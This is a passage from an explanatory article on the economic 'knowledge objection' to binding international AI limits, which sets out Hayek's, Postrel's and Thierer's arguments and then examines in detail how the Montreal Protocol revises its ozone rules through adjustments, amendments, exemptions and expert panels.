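# International technology rules designed to be revised, and the knowledge objection to binding AI limits

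## What is the knowledge objection to binding limits on technology?

The knowledge objection is an argument against binding limits on a technology that is still developing. Its proponents say that a central rule-maker, whether a national agency or an international body, lacks the knowledge to set a good limit and cannot gather it. The argument began in economics in the 1940s as a case against central planning. Critics now use it against proposals to limit artificial intelligence (AI) by international agreement.

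In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Others have proposed requiring a regulator's approval for AI models above a certain size. Proposals commonly use a compute threshold, which applies a rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Critics of binding limits doubt that anyone can choose that amount well.

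One possible answer is to write rules that change as evidence comes in. The usual examples are the Montreal Protocol of 1987, an international agreement on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the 1976 US guidelines on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. In both cases, the rule-makers acted before the science had settled and rewrote the rules within a few years. Governments tightened the ozone limits, while US officials loosened the DNA guidelines within six years.

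### Hayek: knowledge that no planner holds

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the Austrian-born economist Hayek (1945) asked whether one authority should plan an economy or many people should each plan their own part. He argued that the problem would be one of logic if a single mind held all the relevant facts, but that those facts exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in the minds of the many people involved.

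Much of the knowledge Hayek had in mind is ordinary, such as a shipper knowing which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty, or an estate agent knowing of an opening that will be gone next month. Hayek thought a central office could not collect such facts even by asking for them, because compiling statistics means grouping together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be decisive. He concluded that the choice should be left to the "man on the spot".

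That person still needs some information about the wider world, which Hayek argued prices provide. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, its users use less, and people who make substitutes adjust in turn. They do not need to know whether a mine has closed or a new use for tin has appeared, and most never find out.

Hayek was arguing against a plan for a whole economy, which is very different from a safety limit on one technology. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) notes that Hayek's arguments nonetheless served for decades as the basis for rejecting regulation of all kinds, including rules on the release of new products. Hayek also allowed that a body of well-chosen experts may be in the best position to command scientific knowledge, though someone then has to choose the experts. People who borrow his argument tend to skip this concession. A good limit needs both scientific knowledge,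 such as whether a chemical destroys ozone, and knowledge much closer to the shipper's, such as how a particular factory could manage without that chemical.

Prices also convey less information here than in the tin example. Tin gets more expensive when it is scarce because buyers compete for it, but refrigerants did not get more expensive as they damaged the ozone layer, because buyers did not pay for the damage. When the harm falls on people outside the sale, prices can only partly serve as Hayek's alternative to a central authority.

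### Postrel: rules that leave room for trial and error

Virginia Postrel, then editor of the magazine Reason, carried the argument over from planning to rule-making in *The Bonds of Life* (1998), an essay adapted from her book *The Future and Its Enemies*. The book contrasts two attitudes to the future. As the economist Lynne Kiesling (2024), in *Progress and Its Enemies*, summarises it, "stasists" want change to be predictable and under control, while "dynamists" accept that progress comes from scattered experiments whose results nobody can foresee. Postrel does not want a world without rules. She wants rules of a certain type, which she calls dynamist, and she gives them five features:

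- They let people, alone or in groups, act on their own knowledge.
- They apply to simple, generic units that people can combine in many ways. Her example is the shipping container, which holds chainsaws or dolls equally well.
- They let people make lasting commitments that others can understand and enforce.
- They protect criticism, competition and feedback.
- They provide a framework inside which people can set up narrower, competing sets of rules.

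Trial and error depends most on protecting criticism and competition. People must be free to try things and to show that what others have tried does not work or that something else works better. Postrel adds that nobody should be able to experiment while sheltered from the effects of failure.

Postrel accepts strict, detailed rules as long as people can leave for a competing set. McDonald's may fix one menu for every restaurant because customers can eat somewhere else. A worldwide limit on AI would fail that test by design, because if it worked, no developer could move to a country outside it. A limit that governments revised every year would fail it too, and those governments would have no rival set of rules in force to compare theirs with.

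### Thierer: the objection applied to global AI controls

Adam Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he calls control of AI through a global regulatory authority "both unwise and unlikely to work". These are two separate arguments, and only one is about knowledge.

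"Unlikely to work" is about politics. Thierer argues that no major power will restrict itself while its adversaries press ahead, and states that do sign may cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then built up a huge secret programme. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a Hoover Institution paper, develops this argument. It points out that a training run on rented cloud computers looks from outside like a weather forecast, that states defect from agreements when compliance gets expensive, and that the benefits of AI give too many people a reason to oppose restraint. A treaty body would face these problems even if it knew exactly the right limit, and it could still pick the wrong limit even if it had perfect inspectors, so the two arguments need separate answers.

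The knowledge objection is part of the case for calling binding limits "unwise". Thierer's default is "permissionless innovation", a general freedom to develop new capabilities. He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, under which developers generally have to wait for a regulator to approve the technology. In his view, waiting means losing chances to learn by experiment as well as products. He also holds that the course of a technology is very hard to predict because our knowledge is limited. He wants governments and developers to communicate constantly, and many overlapping bodies to set informal norms, instead of a central authority.

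Thierer does make exceptions. He finds precaution most justifiable when a harm is, for example, highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, and he accepts that autonomous weapons may call for some precaution. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether advanced AI should be an exception too. The "highly probable" test is hard to apply to an untried technology because people disagree about the probability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose proposals Thierer discusses at length, starts from the same uncertainty but reaches a different conclusion. He wrote that our approach to risks to human survival "cannot be one of trial-and-error".

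### The four parts of the objection

People who hold the knowledge objection usually present it as a single argument. The Adam Smith Institute's *We can't regulate if we don't know* argues that AI's own developers do not know what people will want from it, that officials know even less, and that the state should therefore stand back and let the market experiment. This combines at least two claims, one about what officials know and one about how anyone finds out. The objection as a whole has four parts.

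Ignorance at the start means that the rule-maker does not know the right limit when writing the rule. Forecasts of solar power show how badly even specialists can misjudge a technology. Winter and Bullock report in *Radical Optionality* that the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, predicted for over a decade that solar growth would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing at roughly 25% a year. A rule based on those forecasts would have been wrong early, and the error would have grown. How much this matters for a revisable rule depends on whether the ignorance is temporary. Depp argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* (2026) that uncertainty is a permanent feature of innovation and that better data will not remove it. The solar case supports a milder claim, because although the agency kept misjudging future growth, anyone could count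 the panels already installed.

Scattered knowledge means that somebody knows the relevant facts but the rule-maker does not. Postrel's example is the fishing port of Alanya in Turkey, where overfishing in the 1970s threatened the stocks and led to fights. The local cooperative spent more than a decade trying out ways to share the fishing spots, and settled on a rotation that gives every boat two turns a year at each location. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied the case, judged that central officials could not have written such rules without posting staff to fish there for a long time. National law did play a part by permitting cooperatives to make these arrangements. In AI, the companies that build the models hold the scattered knowledge, but much of it can be written down, such as test results, whereas a fisher may be unable to explain what makes a spot good. A duty to report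 would therefore give rule-makers the test results, but not know-how like the fisher's.

Blocked discovery occurs when a limit stops the activity that would have shown whether the limit was needed. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument against a pause at the level of GPT-4. Alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to behave as intended, make progress by finding a fault, trying a correction and checking the result. Under the pause they could do that only on models no stronger than GPT-4, which the essay says they could already align fairly well. Faults that appear only in stronger models would stay hidden, and nobody would know whether the pause had prevented anything. The argument depends on the assumption that researchers have little left to learn about stronger models by studying weaker ones.

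Failure to revise means that a rule stays in place after the evidence no longer supports it. In 1966 the British hairdresser Vidal Sassoon moved to New York and found that he needed to pass a state test in finger waving and reverse pincurling, techniques he said nobody had used since the silent films. The head of the state's cosmetology department defended the old standards. Sassoon eventually got a promise that the test would change, but it took someone of his fame to get it. Postrel reports that about thirty years later, a stylist who did only African-style braiding was suing California over a licence built around chemical treatments. In the extract published by the International Center for Law & Economics, Depp thinks AI rules would do worse than stay unchanged, because politics would steadily turn limited oversight into expansive control.

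An answer to one of these parts may leave the others unanswered. A standing panel of scientists can reduce the initial ignorance year by year without ever learning what engineers inside the companies know. Reporting duties can bring in scattered knowledge, but no company can report the result of an experiment that the limit forbids. An expiry date forces somebody to review the rule but doesn't provide any new evidence. Licensed experiments above the limit would address blocked discovery, but the rule could still stay unchanged whatever they found.

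### Adaptive regimes: a fixed goal and changing measures

Accepting Hayek's premise about the limits of human knowledge does not rule out regulation. *Epistemic Humility as a Principle of Adaptive Regulation*, a post on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s Notice & Comment blog, opens with his line about how little people know of what they imagine they can design. It recommends that rulemaking drop the assumption that a diligent agency can get a rule right the first time. On this view, regulators should respond to their ignorance by making rules that can be corrected.

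In *The Montreal Protocol*, the environmental policy scholar Parson (1998) defined this idea precisely. Parson's adaptive regime pursues "an unchanging goal" while supporting efforts to identify, synthesise and absorb new knowledge, and it uses the results to revise control measures, policies and institutions. Parson proposed that the ozone agreement was the first global environmental regime to fit this definition.

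The goal of the ozone agreement is fixed: to protect the ozone layer. The measures, which are lists of chemicals with limits and dates, can be revised. Because the goal doesn't change, anyone can ask whether a revision serves it. If the goal could change too, a government that gave up on protection under pressure from industry could call that an adaptation.

Parson and Postrel also disagree here. Both want a layer that changes slowly beneath one that changes quickly, and Postrel borrows the image of a building whose foundations outlast its furniture. But her slow layer consists of general rules of conduct that, she insists, "do not dictate results", whereas Parson's is a result. A critic in Postrel's tradition could therefore accept every revision procedure in an AI agreement and still object to a single authority pursuing a single outcome. The definition directly addresses ignorance at the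 start and failure to revise, but it does not resolve the problem of blocked discovery, because it does not require the measures to leave room for experiments.

### Treaties, protocols and guidelines

How easily a regime can revise its measures depends partly on its legal form. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* describes a treaty, in the broad sense, as a written agreement between states or international organisations that the parties intend to be binding under international law. Some treaties state only general aims and leave the specific duties to a later agreement called a protocol. The Montreal Protocol, for example, builds on the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which states had concluded two years earlier.

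By ratifying a treaty, a state agrees to be legally bound by it. *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022), from the ombudsman's office of Samoa, lists the usual steps for UN treaties: the state signs, its parliament or other competent body follows the domestic procedure, and the government sends a formal document to the UN Secretary-General. Any of these steps can take years or fail.

A guideline sets a standard without the force of law. Thierer calls the wider group of informal rules, norms and agreements "soft law". Officials can revise a guideline more quickly because they don't have to go back to a legislature, but something other than the law has to push people to follow it. For the recombinant DNA guidelines, the US National Institutes of Health did this by making compliance a condition of its research grants.

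Changing a treaty is harder. An amendment formally changes the treaty's text and, according to the United Nations guide, requires the same formalities as the original agreement. Many treaties set their own rules for amendments, but where a treaty has none, every party must consent. Under the Montreal Protocol, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, so each amendment requires another round of national procedures. If a regime could change its limits only this way, they would always lag behind the science. The protocol's negotiators also gave it a faster way to change them.

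## How does the Montreal Protocol change its own rules?

In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to cooperate on monitoring, research and data exchange to protect the ozone layer. The convention did not require any country to use less of any chemical, according to the short history in *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025), a report from IISD, an institute that covers UN environmental talks. Limits on chemical use followed in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987.

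The main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, and in 1985 three British scientists published evidence of a hole that opened over Antarctica every spring. But Birmpili (2018) writes in *Montreal Protocol at 30* that substitutes either did not exist or looked too expensive, the argument for controls rested on theory, and some of the main industries opposed any limit.

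The negotiators settled on halving CFC use. The original wording of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* required each developed country to hold its CFC use at the 1986 level from July 1989, then reduce it to 20% below that level from July 1993 and 50% below from July 1998. It only froze the use of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries got a grace period.

These limits apply to a country's total for each group of chemicals. A country's consumption is what it produces plus what it imports minus what it exports, and each chemical in a group counts in proportion to the damage it does to ozone. A government can therefore phase out one CFC faster than another, and countries can transfer production allowances to each other, so the negotiators did not have to know which factory could switch most cheaply. That partly weakens the objection that the relevant knowledge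 is scattered, though somebody still had to choose the total.

### The revision cycle, step by step

The article that set the first limits also contains the procedure for changing them. The version now in force, in the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), works like this:

1. The parties (the states that have joined, plus the European Union) assess the limits. Article 6 required them to do so in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment.
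2. If somebody proposes a change, the treaty's secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus.
4. If those efforts fail, they can vote as a last resort.
5. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the official text, notifies every party of the decision. Six months later it binds all of them, unless the decision sets a different date.

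A proposed adjustment can become binding on every party in little more than a year. No parliament has to approve it, because each state accepted the procedure when it ratified the Protocol. A government that dislikes an adjustment can avoid it only by leaving the treaty.

The cycle requires the parties to review the evidence on a schedule, but not to act on it. Under Article 2(9), they "may decide" to change a limit after an assessment. If they make no decision, the existing limit stays in force.

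The rules for the fallback vote have changed once. In 1987, a change needed the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. Countries that together used more than half could therefore block any change. In 1990, the parties replaced the consumption test. A change now needs two-thirds overall, a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. Without the separate majorities, developing countries could outvote everyone else, since they make up more than two-thirds of the membership. The consumption test would also have worked less well over time, because voting weight would have passed to the countries still using CFCs as rich countries stopped.

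In practice the parties have made decisions by consensus. The possibility of a vote may still help them reach agreement, because a country that knows it could be outvoted has more reason to settle.

Under the 1987 text, the 50% cut would take effect automatically in 1998 unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. An ordinary change needed support from parties representing only half of consumption. The drafters thus made it harder to cancel the deepest cut than to go beyond it. This is an early case of continuation by default, in which a limit stands unless the parties agree to lift it.

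### Adjustments and amendments

The fast procedure, an adjustment under Article 2(9), can change only the amounts and dates for chemicals already on the Protocol's lists and the official estimates of how much damage each one does. To control a new chemical, the parties need an amendment under Article 2(10), which binds only the states that ratify it.

At the London meeting of June 1990, the parties tightened the existing CFC and halon limits by adjustment and added ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and the solvent methyl chloroform by amendment. The adjustment bound all existing parties without ratification, but the amendment bound only those that ratified it.

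An amendment can take years to come into force. The one agreed in Beijing in 1999 did so only in 2002, as Klaus Töpfer, then head of the UN Environment Programme, notes in the foreword to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003). That amendment added a single chemical, bromochloromethane, to the lists.

The parties use trade restrictions and funding to push countries that lag behind. The Protocol restricts trade in controlled chemicals with countries outside it. In 1997 the parties extended this to one chemical controlled under an amendment, banning trade in it with any country that had not ratified that amendment. The London meeting also created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. IISD reports that by November 2025, 197 parties had ratified every amendment except the newest.

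This division makes political sense because a state that has agreed to control CFCs has accepted the principle and is arguing about the pace, whereas a new chemical may bring in an industry that had no part in the original bargain. But it also means that countries can quickly correct only the errors the regime's founders half expected. An adjustment can fix a wrong date in about a year, while adding a chemical the founders missed takes several years and may never apply to every country.

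### One schedule, revised twice

The parties revised the CFC schedule for developed countries twice within five years.

| Meeting | CFC limit for developed countries, compared with 1986 | Evidence the parties had |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from July 1989, 20% cut from July 1993, 50% cut from July 1998 | The 1974 theory and the Antarctic hole reported in 1985, whose cause scientists still disputed |
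| London, 1990 | 50% cut from 1995, 85% cut from 1997, zero from 2000 | The 1987 Antarctic expedition, which linked the hole to chlorine, and a 1988 review that found a small worldwide decline |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut from 1994, zero from 1996 | The 1991 assessment, which found losses over the middle latitudes in spring and summer as well as winter |

The 1987 schedule would have let a developed country consume a total of about four times its 1986 consumption from 1995 to 2000. The 1990 schedule reduced that total to about one and a half times 1986 consumption, and the 1992 schedule reduced it to a quarter of 1986 consumption.

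Governments signed the first agreement on 16 September 1987, while scientists were still taking measurements over Antarctica. Gallagher (1992), in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*, reports that in August the ozone overhead would have formed a layer 3 millimetres thick if brought down to sea level. By early October, about three weeks after the signing, the layer would have been 1.3 millimetres thick, and more than 97% of the ozone at an altitude of around 16.5 kilometres had gone.

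The following year the Ozone Trends Panel, a review led by NASA, corrected the worldwide ozone record for natural variation and found a small but statistically significant decline between 1979 and 1986. The panel thought CFCs and other trace gases might well be responsible. The worldwide decline mattered because the Antarctic hole alone could have been a local oddity.

The original limit was too weak even if every country obeyed it. Common CFCs and halons last 75 to 110 years in the atmosphere, so only about 1% breaks down each year. Emissions at half the old level would still have added CFCs faster than the atmosphere could remove them. Gallagher judged that by 1990 the treaty had failed in its central aim of halting further ozone depletion.

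If the parties had waited until they knew the right limit, they would not have signed the protocol in 1987. They set a limit that turned out to be wrong and then corrected it twice, which is roughly what defenders of revisable rules would hope for. The sequence alone doesn't prove that the science caused the revisions, because substitutes were also improving and getting cheaper over the same years.

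### Which way did the rules move?

The parties have adopted adjustments at seven meetings, and at six of them they made the limits stricter overall. The exception, in 2018, was minor.

| Meeting | Main adjustment | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | CFCs and halons to end by 2000 | Tighter |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | CFCs to end by 1996, halons by 1994 | Tighter |
| Vienna, 1995 | Lower cap on HCFCs, and an end date for methyl bromide | Tighter |
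| Montreal, 1997 | Earlier end date for methyl bromide | Tighter, with a broader exemption |
| Beijing, 1999 | End dates for the extra production that supplied developing countries | Tighter |
| Montreal, 2007 | HCFCs in developing countries to end in 2030 instead of 2040 | Tighter |
| Quito, 2018 | More permitted uses for the last small allowance of HCFCs | Looser |

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) are substitutes for CFCs that damage ozone less but still damage it. When developed countries stopped using them in 2020, the Protocol left a small allowance for servicing existing refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment. At Quito, the parties opened that allowance to a few other uses, including older fire-protection equipment and solvents for making rocket engines, without increasing its size.

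Some of the smaller changes also moved towards leniency. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* shows that in 1995 the parties lowered the official estimate of the damage done by methyl bromide, a fumigant for soil and crops, from 0.7 to 0.6 of that done by the same weight of CFC-11, a common CFC. This did not affect the percentage limits, because methyl bromide is the only chemical in its group and the new figure applied equally to the baseline. Two years later the parties widened an exemption for "critical agricultural uses" of methyl bromide to cover "critical uses" in general.

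The treaty seems to permit loosening its limits as well as tightening them. Article 2(9) refers to "further adjustments and reductions", and since the drafters listed adjustments separately from reductions, an adjustment could presumably raise a limit. Article 2(10) explicitly lets the parties remove chemicals from the lists as well as add them. The 1987 text also let the parties cancel the 50% cut if the science turned out to be reassuring.

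The treaty does, however, favor tighter limits over looser ones. Its preamble names the elimination of ozone-depleting chemicals as the ultimate objective, subject to developments in scientific knowledge. A government proposing a higher CFC limit would have had to explain how the increase served that objective. The treaty also lets any party adopt stricter limits than it requires, but not weaker ones.

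Critics of binding limits worry most about rules that stay strict after the danger has turned out to be small. The CFC record cannot show whether the Montreal Protocol would have loosened its limits in that case, because the evidence on CFCs kept pointing to greater danger. A regime that followed the evidence would therefore have produced the same schedule as one that could only tighten. Loosening might also have been hard, because companies that had paid for new factories to make substitutes would have had little wish to see CFCs return.

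Sometimes the parties review a limit and leave it unchanged. Developing countries that otherwise end HCFC consumption in 2030 may use an average of 2.5% of their baseline until 2040 to service old equipment. In July 2025 delegates considered this allowance and agreed to keep it, and they did not think a formal decision was necessary.

### Exemptions for essential uses

If a general limit is too strict for a particular product, the parties can allow an exception without changing the limit. The zero limit on CFCs applies "save to the extent that" the parties permit production or consumption for uses they agree are essential. The limit on halons has the same clause.

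In 1992 the parties defined a use as essential if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and if it has no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. A government nominates the use and states the quantity it wants. The treaty's technology panel reviews the request, and the parties approve an amount for particular years.

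The main exemption was for asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to propel the drug. Manufacturers needed years to reformulate and test each medicine, so a ban without exemptions would have taken working inhalers away from patients. The parties granted allowances for inhalers for roughly two decades after 1996, and ended them as replacements became available.

The procedure puts the burden of proof on the people who know most about the product. A negotiator cannot know how long a new inhaler will take to develop, but its manufacturer can make a fair estimate and has a strong incentive to come forward with it. The manufacturer also has an incentive to exaggerate, so someone independent has to check its claims. Exemptions work much less well for products that haven't been invented yet, because there are no existing users to apply for them.

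Owners can also keep using recovered chemicals, because the Protocol does not count recycled chemicals as production. Aircraft still carry halon 1301 to put out fires, more than thirty years after developed countries had to stop making it, because the industry lacks effective alternatives. At the November 2025 meeting, the parties encouraged governments to reconsider trade restrictions that stop recovered halon from reaching the airlines that need it.

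### HFCs: the substitute that became a problem

Many companies switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) as they gave up CFCs and then HCFCs. HFCs contain no chlorine and do not destroy ozone, so the switch counted as a success under a treaty about the ozone layer. But HFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 their consumption was growing by 10–15% a year, mainly because of the Protocol's own phase-outs and the spread of cooling equipment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

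Because HFCs were not on the Protocol's lists, the parties could not limit them by adjustment. They needed an amendment, which they agreed on in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016 after seven years of negotiation. It commits developed countries to cut HFCs by 85% from their baselines by 2036. Most developing countries must cut them by 80% by 2045, and a smaller group by 85% by 2047. The amendment came into force in January 2019, and 175 of the 198 parties had ratified it by October 2026.

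The secretariat projects that the amendment will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

The delay came less from missing science than from a goal that left out the climate. Parson's definition of an adaptive regime includes an unchanging goal, which gives the parties a reason to overlook harms outside it. They had to stretch the goal to deal with HFCs, and justified this legally with the Vienna Convention's duty to protect people and the environment from adverse effects, including changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer.

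The parties also had less information when they wrote the Kigali limits than they had in 1987, when the baseline year was already over. For most developing countries, the Kigali baseline depends partly on average HFC consumption in 2020–2022, which was still in the future when the parties agreed to it. A country could therefore raise its later allowance by using more HFCs in those years. The COVID-19 pandemic then disrupted consumption during that period, and in 2023 the parties had to consider its effect on some countries' baselines.

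### CFC-11 and the chemicals used up in factories

The Protocol relies on governments to report what their industries produce, but in 2018 only air samples revealed a failure in that system. By 2010 the Protocol had banned production of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, for ordinary uses everywhere. Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the chemical's atmospheric concentration was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, which probably meant that somebody was making it again.

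In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the rise to eastern China. Global emissions then dropped back. The limit was already right, so revising it would not have solved the problem, which was wrong data on compliance. The researchers could find the region because monitoring stations happened to be downwind of it.

A slower failure concerns feedstocks, the chemicals that factories use to make other chemicals. The Protocol's definition of production excludes them. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces this exclusion to an assumption that only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape into the air. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), the 2022 scientific assessment had already found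 larger emissions than expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that these emissions, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

The parties have been slow to respond. IISD reports that some delegations at their November 2025 meeting in Nairobi objected to the burden of supplying emissions data, and one pointed out that the treaty exempts feedstocks. Delegates could not even agree to ask the technology panel for scenarios of how these emissions might affect the ozone layer, and they postponed the decision. Critics of regulation usually describe a failure to loosen strict rules, but here the parties failed to tighten a lenient one after the evidence turned against it.

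### Measuring the recovery

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat's account of the November 2026 meeting in Kigali. The 2022 assessment projected that, if current policies stayed in place, ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, as Carbon News reports. The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full report will follow at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

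One year's ozone hole is weak evidence of whether the treaty is working, because weather also affects the hole's size. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. The hole would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air had still contained as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as in 2000.

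The parties therefore need long, unbroken records, and measurements from enough places to find the source of a leak, but both are in doubt. In September 2026 the WMO warned that the ability to track long-term recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

Emissions of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas and a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, are also partly unexplained. In 2025 the expert panels told the parties that measurements of the air indicated 9.6 to 13.3 thousand tonnes more emissions than reports and estimates from industry could account for. One delegation wanted to ask for more detail on eastern China, where the discrepancy had begun around 2015. Others objected to naming a region, and the final decision did not name one.

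At the same meeting the parties set aside $100,000 to continue evaluating sites for new monitoring stations, many of them in regions with little coverage. A year later in Kigali they discussed who would pay for the stations, who would own the data and who would be liable if something went wrong. They couldn't agree on operating arrangements for host countries and adopted no decision on the stations. They asked for further analysis on HFC-23 and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily.

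The parties did agree to give the Multilateral Fund $695 million for compliance in 2027–2029, of which $335 million was left over from earlier funding. In 2023 they had agreed on almost $1 billion. To save money on expert work, they also let two of the technical committees report every two years and cut back some in-person meetings.

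## How did the ozone panels learn what the negotiators did not know?

To choose sensible dates for limiting CFCs, governments needed to know how soon factories could manage without them, which air samples could not show. Early attempts to find out underestimated what was possible. In 1979 the Rand Corporation, a US research institute, and a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences each studied how far the country could reduce its CFC use. Rand concluded that the largest cut achievable at any price was 25%, and the committee put it at 50%, according to Parson's *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (2002). By 1996 the limit on CFCs for developed countries was zero.

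### Why the 1979 estimates were so low

Both studies drew on surveys and interviews with industry, and the Academy's committee included a few industry experts. The United States had banned CFC aerosol sprays in 1978, so the easiest cut had already been made. In *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons* (1981), the law professor Rabin summarised Rand's finding that standards based on existing technology would not have affected car air conditioners or building insulation, which were among the most important uses. Rand also found that adopting every feasible standard would have slowed the growth of emissions without stopping it.

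Mooz, Dole and colleagues at Rand later reviewed about 100 ways of reducing emissions. *Technical Options for Reducing Chlorofluorocarbon Emissions* (1982) identified nine that the country could probably adopt without serious economic repercussions. Together, the nine options would have cut emissions by about a third.

This may have been roughly right about what firms could do in 1980, but it was a poor guide to what they could do ten years later, because much of the missing knowledge did not exist yet. The economist Dugoua (2023) notes in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* that some manufacturers began researching substitutes in the late 1970s but gave up around 1981. They expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and saw little sign of regulation that would make anyone pay the difference. A firm that did know how to use fewer CFCs had no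 reason to tell a government that might then require it to do so.

The studies strengthened the case against limits. People who wanted deeper cuts couldn't show that such cuts were feasible, because they lacked the technical authority to contradict the industry. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a freeze on CFC production, and industry blocked it. Ignorance about costs therefore made governments too lenient.

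### Asking the people who used the chemicals

According to *Assessment Panels*, by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), UNEP set up four panels in 1988 to provide the expert advice that the protocol required. They covered atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and the parties approved them in 1989. The technology panel absorbed the economics panel after 1990.

The panel's organisers worked in a hurry and with little political oversight, so they could largely choose their own members and methods. They quickly decided that private companies had most of the expertise they needed. They divided the work by use, with separate groups for refrigerants, solvents, foams and aerosols. Each group could then ask what might replace a particular chemical in a particular job, a question engineers could answer, rather than whether the world could give up CFCs. UNEP records that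 110 experts from 22 countries prepared the first report in 1989, and 240 experts from 38 countries prepared the next.

Most of the panel's members came from companies that used CFCs. These companies knew what a substitute had to do and, unlike CFC producers, had no particular attachment to the old chemicals. The organisers at first excluded the producers' experts because the negotiators distrusted those firms after years of obstruction. The exclusion was contentious because it gave up a lot of chemical knowledge, and the panel reversed it in 1990, once the first assessment was complete.

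Company experts can still bend their advice to suit their employers, so the panel grouped experts who understood the same technology but wanted different things. The maker of a new solvent would gain from a rapid switch, while the electronics firm that had to buy it would lose if the switch came too soon. Each knew enough to notice when the other exaggerated. The groups also had protection from antitrust law, which otherwise makes it risky for competitors to meet and compare plans.

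Parson reports that the panel frequently found that countries could cut further and faster than people had believed, and that these judgments usually proved accurate or slightly cautious. Governments seldom disputed them, and when they did, they complained that the panel was too timid about as often as they complained that it was too bold.

The halon group, for example, was cautious in its first assessment. Its members could not agree that a full phase-out was feasible, because no substitute worked as well in fire extinguishers. Developed countries nevertheless stopped producing halons by 1994, two years before they stopped producing CFCs. Users found they could avoid many unnecessary discharges and manage with the large stock they already had.

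The panel's advice also went directly to the parties without political editing, according to the *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023). In a 2016 essay for Harvard's Belfer Center, Jack Schick, a former US delegate to the UN climate talks, contrasts the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Governments can leave out or qualify findings in the IPCC's summaries, he writes, but they cannot change the ozone panel's reports.

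### Why firms shared what they knew

Oddly, companies sent some of their best engineers to help governments restrict the companies' own materials. Parson's explanation is that the companies already faced restrictions. The technology panel began work soon after the 1987 protocol had committed countries to halving CFC use, and there were widespread calls to go further. Firms in countries that had already removed CFCs from aerosols faced a difficult cut because they had no easy reductions left. Even the largest firms couldn't assemble as much expertise alone as a working group could, so they sent people to get help.

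Members also learned early which uses were proving difficult and which products might sell, and they could work closely with respected specialists from rival firms. Parson treats these benefits as real but secondary, because firms first joined out of a need to meet the limits.

This cooperation produced results in electronics, where manufacturers used a CFC solvent to wash soldering residue off circuit boards. The IPCC's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer* describes how, soon after the protocol was signed, large electronics companies formed a cooperative to share ways of eliminating such chemicals. Some firms found that they could make the boards without washing them, which also improved productivity. One major obstacle was a US military specification that required cleaning with CFC-113. The Defense Department replaced it with a performance standard, so suppliers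 could use any method that gave a good enough result. Postrel's preference for general rules over detailed ones fits this episode well, although it took a binding limit to expose the bad rule.

Parson gives three conditions for this sort of assessment to succeed:

- The problem is hard enough, and narrow enough, that experts from several organisations can solve more of it together than any one of them could alone.
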